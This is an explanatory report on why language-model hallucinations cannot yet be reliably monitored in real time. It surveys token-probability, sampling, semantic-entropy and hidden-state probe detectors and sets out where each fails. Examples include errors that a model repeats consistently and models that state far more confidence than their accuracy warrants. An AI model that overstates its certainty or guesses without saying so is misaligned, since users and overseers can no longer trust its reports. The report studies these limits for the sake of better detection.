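# Why language model hallucination and behaviour cannot yet be reliably monitored in real time

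## What would a real-time monitor have to do?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false and just as fluent. False statements like these are usually called hallucinations.

A real-time monitor would have to assess a model's output while people are using the model, early enough to stop, change or flag a false statement before anyone relies on it. It would also have to detect when a model in use starts to behave differently. Researchers have built many partial versions of such a monitor, but none is reliable across ordinary use. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, lists real-time assessment among the challenges that remain even with models that can reason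 through hard problems.

### How a model produces text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it takes the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a test suite for hallucination detectors, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps:

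P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the probability that a certain token comes next given the text before it, not the probability that a statement is true. Suppose a user asks when an obscure composer died, and the model gives 1781 a probability of 0.3 and 1783 a probability of 0.2. These probabilities reflect patterns in the model's training text. If the composer died in 1783, the model will still choose 1781 more often, and the rest of the sentence will read the same as it would with the right year.

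Statements that a language model rates as more probable tend to be more accurate, because people writing about widely discussed events give the right date more often than a wrong one. The probabilities may therefore contain signs of error, and much detection research looks for them. But text generation doesn't include a check of claims against the world unless a developer adds one.

### What counts as a hallucination

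Definitions of hallucination vary. Lamba and colleagues count anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. A slightly narrower definition is enough for thinking about monitors: a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was given.

A factual error is a claim that conflicts with the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three well-known chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong, along with the wrong year.

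An unfaithful statement conflicts with a text the model has been given. The common case is a summary that contains something its source does not, but the text can be as short as one word. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

Either failure can occur without the other. A faithful summary of a mistaken news story repeats the story's falsehood. If a summary adds a true fact from elsewhere, it is unfaithful even though everything in it is correct. A monitor therefore has to identify which standard applies before it can check the output, and a user who pastes in a document and asks a vague question about it may not have made that clear.

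### Two jobs, and how they differ from testing

Most people think of a real-time monitor as judging one answer to one prompt. It has to allow or block a particular statement, such as a drug dose, within seconds.

Noticing that a system has changed requires different evidence. One wrong dose is almost no evidence of a change, since the model may have made that mistake at the same rate for months. Someone has to compare many answers to similar prompts over time. The change may also involve no falsehood. A model might start to decline medical questions it used to answer, or answer them at half the length. Such changes do happen under a fixed product name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's flagship model, cautions that comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published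 at their launch.

Both jobs differ from testing before release, though they are easy to confuse with it. Testers choose the prompts, usually know the right answers, take as long as they like and report an average. That average may not describe the product people use. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reports that OpenAI openly says its published scores come from the best possible conditions and may differ slightly from those of the models most ChatGPT users get. Even if the average were perfectly accurate, a user who knew that a model is wrong 4% of the time would still need to know whether the answer they are reading is one of the wrong ones.

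### What the monitor has to work with

The hardest condition is the lack of a reference answer. In Li and colleagues' test suite, GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, with access to the reference answers. A live monitor would not have these, because a user who already had the right answer would have little reason to ask.

A monitor also has to work quickly, because chatbots usually display text as they produce it, and a reader may act on the first sentence before the model has finished the last. Some detectors compare several further answers to the same prompt, which multiplies the computation and the wait. Li and colleagues timed the detectors in their suite and found that gathering the evidence, rather than scoring it, often takes most of the time.

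A monitor would also have to handle long answers. A page of text may hold thirty claims, two of them false. Li and colleagues define the standard detection task as a function that takes the prompt and the whole answer and returns 0 for truthful or 1 for hallucinated. They acknowledge finer versions that judge sentences, single facts or named entities, but they kept to whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across summaries, computer code and other kinds of output. That choice is sensible for a test suite but suits a monitor less well, because a warning that something on the page is wrong leaves the reader to check all thirty claims.

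The monitor also has to work on whatever task a user brings. Li and colleagues complain that most studies test a detector on a narrow set of tasks, typically factual questions or mathematics. Their own suite has 17 datasets, including summarisation, programming, software tool use and multilingual questions. Users of a public chatbot bring all of these tasks, sometimes in one conversation.

Finally, what a monitor can measure depends on who runs it. Researchers distinguish three levels of access:

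- **Black-box access** means seeing only the text. A detector can ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.
- **Gray-box access** adds the probabilities of the tokens, so that a detector can measure how evenly the model spread its bets.
- **White-box access** adds the model's internal states. A model computes in a stack of layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A detector can look for patterns in those lists.

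The developer of a closed commercial model has white-box access to it, but a hospital or law firm that pays to use the model often sees only the text. The people with most reason to distrust an answer therefore tend to have the least information for judging it. They can use a detection method that needs hidden states only if they run an open model themselves or the developer runs the detector for them.

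### Measuring a detector

The detector is the part of a monitor that scores each piece of output for how likely it is to be hallucinated. Someone sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any output that scores above it. The counts below come from an invented example in which a detector has judged 1,000 statements.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
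| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of sound statements that it wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%). Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are hallucinated (10% here). A detector with respectable recall and a low false positive rate can therefore still raise more false alarms than correct ones, as this one does with 90 false alarms and 80 correct flags.

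Most research papers report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen sound statement. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound statements score 0.5 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure because it covers every possible threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. A working monitor has to use one threshold and will make the errors that come with it.

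### Why models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of text in a large collection. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into a useful assistant and often try to make it hallucinate less.

Their account of pretraining compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Take an even mix of valid statements from the training text and random errors. Let the model sort them by its own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

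error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. The standard pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

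Sorting fails on arbitrary facts. No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model that has not learned the date from its training text cannot work it out. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears many times. But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

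The bound assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but real text has them, and models reproduce some of them. Some hallucinations also have causes other than rarity. The miscount of Ds in DEEPSEEK has more to do with a poor fit between the model and the task, since models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

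None of this forces a finished assistant to make things up, since it could reply "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants often fail to do so because of how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 10% chance of success has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 90% likely to be right.

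Recent models show the trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This guessing makes monitoring harder, because an admission of ignorance is the one warning that anyone can see in the text without a detector, and the usual grading trains models not to give it.

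### How often current models hallucinate

Published rates for late 2026 run from a few per cent to more than half, largely because they count different things.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers. The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have held back. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third lowest, at 8%, which suggests that a model with modest knowledge can do well on this measure if it declines often enough.

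Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same test on net score, which rewards right answers and subtracts for wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the questions it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate, as the test defines it, is above 50%. Whether 12% or 50% is the fairer description depends on what the reader wants to know. Scores have risen steeply since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero, even though the test then included questions that were later removed because they had become too easy.

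In September 2026, OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini found that the announcement had temporarily shown 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items, so it is hard to tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of.

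The card describes one hallucination test, on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures. These conversations are deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production. The card's section on hallucinations gives no estimate of the production rates, which anyone setting a threshold for a ChatGPT monitor would need to predict how many of its flags would be right.

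## Can a model's uncertainty reveal its hallucinations?

Many hallucination detectors assume that when a model lacks a fact, its output will show signs of uncertainty, such as low token probabilities, a modest confidence rating, or answers that change when someone repeats the question. A detector can check for any of these signs without a reference answer, which makes them attractive for live monitoring. These signs differ in how much access to the model they require and how much extra text the model has to generate.

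### Token probability

The detectors that use the least compute reuse probabilities the model has already calculated, so they need gray-box access but no extra generations. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "John Smith is a". The model has little information for predicting the next word, so it spreads its probability over many words, and the one it picks is likely to be wrong.

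The detector has to turn the token probabilities into one score. Suppose a model writes "He died in 1781" about an obscure composer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3 for the four words (treating each word as one token). The negative logarithms, which are higher for less expected words, are 0.11, 0.22, 0.05 and 1.20. Their average is 0.40. Perplexity, a common summary, is e raised to that average, or about 1.5. Averaging dilutes the high value for the year, and a longer sentence would dilute it further. Taking the maximum instead (1.20) preserves that value, but it also picks out unusual but harmless words. A detector can also compute the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens.

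Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on 238 passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73 out of 100, the same as the percentage of inaccurate sentences. The average negative log-probability scored 83 and the maximum scored 88, so the probabilities contain information about errors. The advantage was smaller on the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not false throughout, where guessing scored 30 and the average scored 39.

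Someone with only black-box access to a model can't see its probabilities, and using those of a different, open model worked poorly. The average computed from LLaMA's probabilities scored 75, barely above guessing, although LLaMA's entropy scored 81. Models differ in style, so a word that is ordinary for one can be improbable for another.

### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model how sure it is requires only black-box access and a few extra tokens. To test whether the replies are informative, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for a probability with each answer and graded it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives a probability of 90% and is wrong scores 0.81 on that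 question, while one that always gives 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a random baseline.

Models mostly overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. Gemma-3-4B answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 78 points on average, which implies that it typically claimed to be about 94% sure. In the worst cases, the model's token probabilities were widely spread, a sign of uncertainty that its stated confidence did not reflect.

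*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A monitor could correct ratings that were too high but still varied with accuracy, for example by treating "90%" as "30%", but rescaling cannot recover information from ratings that hardly change. The entropy of the token probabilities, taken from a single answer, separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the ratings did.

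Two studies of model internals help explain the mismatch. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by intervening on them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models encode fairly accurate information about whether they are right, but along an internal direction almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Both studies' remedies require white-box access, so they don't help customers with only black-box access, for whom asking the model how confident it is was the obvious method.

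In a gray-box variant called P(True), researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to "True". Because they read this probability directly instead of having the model write it out, it can show small differences that a stated percentage hides.

### Comparing sampled answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method proposed by Manakul and colleagues, also needs only the text. It assumes that if a model has learned about a subject, its answers will contain much the same facts each time, while invented facts will vary. To test the answer a user received, the software sends the same prompt 20 more times with random sampling switched on, then compares each sentence of the answer with each of the new passages.

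The most accurate version prompts a language model to answer whether each passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 14 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.7. Using only the model's text, this version scored 93 on the GPT-3 passages, against 88 for the best measure based on the model's token probabilities. On the harder task, it scored 53 against 39.

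The method takes a lot of computation, however. The test passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one of them required 20 further passages and about 160 judgements. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation might be impractical. They suggest replacing the language model that makes the judgements with a smaller one trained to recognise contradictions, which scored almost as well (92.5). Fewer sampled passages are also enough for some purposes. With four instead of 20, the correlation between the method's passage scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

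Sampling can't replace an external source. In one of the paper's comparisons, checking the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the score on the harder task from 53 to 65.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences, whereas semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023. Its best-known use as a hallucination detector is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

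The paper addresses a weakness of token probabilities. A model can be certain of a fact and uncertain how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" divide the probability between them, so a naive measure reports doubt where there is none. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 made that judgement in their main tests. The detector then computes the entropy of the groups:

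H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one group, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates p by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group, which requires gray-box access. A simpler version uses the share of answers in the group instead. It requires only the text and performed about as well.

Suppose ten answers about the composer's death fall into three groups:

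| Meaning | Answers | p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in 1781 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Died in 1783 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Died in 1790 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. If all ten answers said 1781, there would be one group with p = 1, and H would be 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. All ten would be wrong, because the composer died in 1783, but they would get the best possible score from the detector.

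The score also applies to the question, not to a particular answer. In the example, a user who happened to receive the correct year, 1783, would get the same warning as one who received 1781.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. The classifier did worse on questions unlike its training examples, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

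Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Long answers are harder to compare, since one biography may cover a person's family and another their career. For these, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question. This did better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but the test covered only 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people. The method also needs more computation for each added claim. Some researchers have since trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which avoids generating extra answers.

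Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that a different random draw could have changed them. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Their definition excludes errors that a model learned from false training text and systematic failures of reasoning, and they write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They still counted such errors in their scores, and took the good results as a sign that confabulations made up a large share of those models' errors.

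### Errors that a model repeats

How much that restriction matters depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that models repeat. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. They tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

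Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which sampling can't reveal, therefore made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. The models came from two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for today's largest systems. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, though they suggest common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility.

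They then tested four types of detector on four models, using equal numbers of each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the models and both question sets. The probe here was trained and tested on the same question set.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
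| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers did not vary, so their entropy is close to zero. Some correct answers vary a little and therefore have higher entropy, which is how a detector can score below 0.5, the level of guessing.

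The fall in the other rows is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it. A model could repeat an error but give it slightly lower probability than it gives to facts, or reject the error when asked to check it. This happens to some extent, since P(True) stays above 0.5 throughout. But the signal is weak, and for some models token probability does little better than guessing. Even the probe, which reads the hidden states directly, loses accuracy.

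### Errors that build on earlier errors

Long answers add a difficulty because the model predicts each new claim partly from those it has already written. Suppose a biography wrongly places the composer in Vienna. The model may go on to name a Viennese teacher and patron. It may assign both claims a high probability given the earlier text, even if they are false.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another, using Claude with web search to check each claim in July 2026. In Qwen3-8B answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The model's token-level entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, jumped at the first fabrication, but half of the jump was gone in less than one token. A monitor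 that tracks entropy would therefore have very little time to catch the error.

Chakrabarti also applied semantic entropy to false claims from four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, comparing each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. The average score was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another one than for the first fabrication in an answer. The detector was therefore weaker on the fabrications that directly followed another, which made up most of the errors and were nearly four times as common as first fabrications.

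Part of this result may come from how the test applied semantic entropy. It sorted the 25 answers by whether they supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of them mentioned the Viennese patron, all 25 would be sorted as "neither" and the entropy would be zero, even though none supported the claim. SelfCheckGPT would count the missing mentions as a lack of support and flag the claim. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a new question about each claim. The test also covered only false claims, so it doesn't show how well the scores would have separated them from true ones. The ratio of follow-on to first fabrications fell from six in the smallest model to just over two in the largest.

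The paper's broader claim that bigger models are less reliable should also be treated with caution. On biography prompts, 57% of Qwen3-4B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and that rate rose by 24 percentage points as the answer went on. Qwen3-32B's rate started at 20% and rose by 22 points. The relative increase is much larger for the bigger model (110% against 43%), but mainly because it started from a lower rate, and its answers were still more accurate overall. Errors do cluster towards the end of long answers, though, and a monitor is most useful if it catches the first one.

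### Cheaper and more active methods

Several methods from 2026 extract more information from a model's uncertainty without generating ten or twenty extra answers. Perplexity ignores the order of token probabilities, so *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the log-probabilities of the top 20 candidates for every token as a time series. A small neural network learns from about 60,000 labelled answers which patterns accompany hallucination. The method needs gray-box access but no extra generations.

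HALT reached a macro-F1 of 67 across ten types of task, using one threshold for all of them. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over hallucinated and sound answers. Perplexity scored 34, hardly better than giving every answer the same label (33). For most of the tests, Shapiro and colleagues took existing answers and used Llama 3.1-8B to calculate the probability it would have given each token. On answers that Llama generated itself, HALT did better than a version of SelfCheckGPT on one dataset and worse on two.

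HALT reads the token sequence both forwards and backwards, so it has to wait for the end of the answer. A monitor of unfinished text can only read forwards, and a version of HALT limited in this way scored 60. The detector also transferred badly between models. The score of the version trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 67 to 54 when it was given Qwen 2.5's, so each model needs its own detector, though training one takes only minutes.

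Diversion decoding actively tests how hard it is to move a model off its answer. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) let the model answer normally, then ask the question again while blocking every word that would lead back to the same answer. When asked for the capital of France with "Paris" blocked, the model kept returning to that answer in other ways, at one point producing "Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections.

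A classifier trained on 1,300 questions turns this resistance into a score, using measurements such as the number of blocked words and how probable they were. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.78 for the 13B version, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy on both models. The method typically used 3.6 times the tokens of the original answer, compared with ten times for semantic entropy. The operator must be able to control the model's choice of each token, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. Abdeen and colleagues tested only short factual answers from two old models.

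Neither method avoids the problem of self-consistent errors. Diversion decoding treats resistance to diversion as certainty, so an error that resists diversion should look like knowledge. HALT might find patterns in the probabilities that simpler scores miss, but it still relies only on the model's own probabilities, and Shapiro and colleagues did not test it on self-consistent errors.

Evidence from outside the model is more promising. Tan and colleagues found that models seldom share their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. They therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on that model's own states had an AUROC of 0.83, while a probe on Llama 3.1-70B's states reached 0.87. Combining the two added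 less than 0.01. This approach could help customers who can't see a model's internal states, because they can run an open model themselves as the second model. It still misses many errors and needs labelled answers for training.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, detect hallucinations without measuring the model's uncertainty. A separate model converts each token of an answer into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point on a path. They use labelled examples to fit two linear rules for predicting the next point, one from accurate text and one from hallucinated text. If the second rule predicts a new answer better, the detector flags it. The detector needs only the text of that one answer. Because it does not rely on the model's uncertainty, an error repeated 15 times is in principle no harder to detect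 than any other, though Wilson and Akrout have not tested it on such errors.

The results vary widely between datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for hallucinated and sound text, reached 99.3% on summaries from a dataset called HaluEval. On FELM, which covers mathematics, science and reasoning, it was at most 68.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In both cases Wilson and Akrout chose the threshold that gave the best result, which a live monitor could not do. The gap suggests that the rules relied more on how HaluEval's false summaries were written than on what makes a statement false. On the GPT-3 biographies, they report beating SelfCheckGPT with a best score of 85 against 82, but 82 is the score of the weakest of SelfCheckGPT's five versions. The strongest scored 93 in the original tests, though it needed 20 extra passages.

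## Can a monitor read the error inside the model?

Uncertainty methods use token probabilities, which the model computes last. The hidden states, the lists of numbers computed at each layer, may also contain information about whether a statement is true, and a detector could use it without generating further answers. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates the probability that the text is hallucinated.

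### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe applies one formula to each token's hidden state:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any total x into a value between 0 and 1.

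Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers (0.5, −1.2 and 2.0), the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1, and b was −1. The dot product would be 0.4 − 0.6 + 2.2 = 2.0. Adding b gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73. The probe would give this token a 73% chance of belonging to a hallucination.

To train the probe, researchers run labelled text through the language model and save the hidden states. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is as close as possible to 1 for hallucinated text and 0 for text without hallucinations.

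The probe adds almost no delay because the model has already computed the hidden state h. In Llama 2 7B, h has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token. The model needs roughly 7 billion to produce that token. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five larger probes on this model. Checking one answer took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating and checking it took about 4.3 seconds in total.

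### Early probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. For example, a text that states "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that this is an old misconception, while one that states that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

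A model can also write something false even if its hidden states contain evidence against it, because it can't take back a token. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, the model writes that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of". The phrase is plausible because many African countries have names that begin this way, but Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. The model can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it ends with "Niger".

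Their method, SAPLMA, uses a small neural network instead of a linear formula. They built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. To make a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", they replaced the number with one from another element's row. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

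The classifier was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score about 50%. When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a few labelled examples and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to the word "true" or "false", OPT was right only 54% of the time. The hidden states therefore held information that prompting did not bring out. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of OPT's 32 layers and found that the 20th worked best. They suggest that the last layer mainly chooses the next token.

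But these were short, prepared sentences, and someone had to label each one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this labelling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of truth. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and calculated how much these differed in meaning. They then split the results into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. The trained probe can predict whether entropy is high or low from a single answer.

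An operator could train such a probe on real users' questions without knowing the right answers. In tests on question-answering datasets, it was more accurate on new tasks than probes trained on correctness labels, but less accurate than methods that sample many answers. It also has the same main weakness as semantic entropy, because its training labels mark the model as certain when it repeats the same error every time.

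### Scoring the risk before an answer begins

Kossen and colleagues also found signs of semantic entropy in the hidden state of the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A warning at that point could be more useful than one that arrives with the answer, because the software could look up a source, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer before the user saw a false statement.

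Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to predict hallucination before the model answers. They argue that at this stage there is no single right or wrong outcome to predict, only a probability of error. They therefore sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, so seven wrong answers gave a target of 0.7. The probe also learns how much weight to give each token of the question, instead of weighting them all equally.

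On SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, probes applied before the answer had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86 across five models, and the same kind of probe applied after the answer had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88. The gap was wider on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.75 before the answer and 0.68 to 0.75 after. Miftakhova and Zaytsev expect the gap to grow with longer answers, since more of the uncertainty then arises during writing. Asking the models before they answered how confident they were gave results close to guessing.

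*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for a similar detector, designed to run while the model starts its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector's AUROC on four sets of questions was 0.82 to 0.87 when it used only the question, and 0.87 to 0.94 when it also used the answer. However, the researchers chose the best layer for each combination of model and dataset, which an operator facing unfamiliar questions could not do. According to the paper, the detector adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed for one token.

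Like semantic entropy, a score based only on the question doesn't apply to a particular answer. If two of the thirty claims in a biography are false, the score can't show which two.

### A probe that checks each name and date

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest attempt at the monitor described at the start of this report. The team trained a probe to detect false entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, by scoring each token as the model writes it. An entity such as a date has a clear beginning and end in the text, so the probe does not have to wait for the sentence to finish, as a system that checks whole claims usually must.

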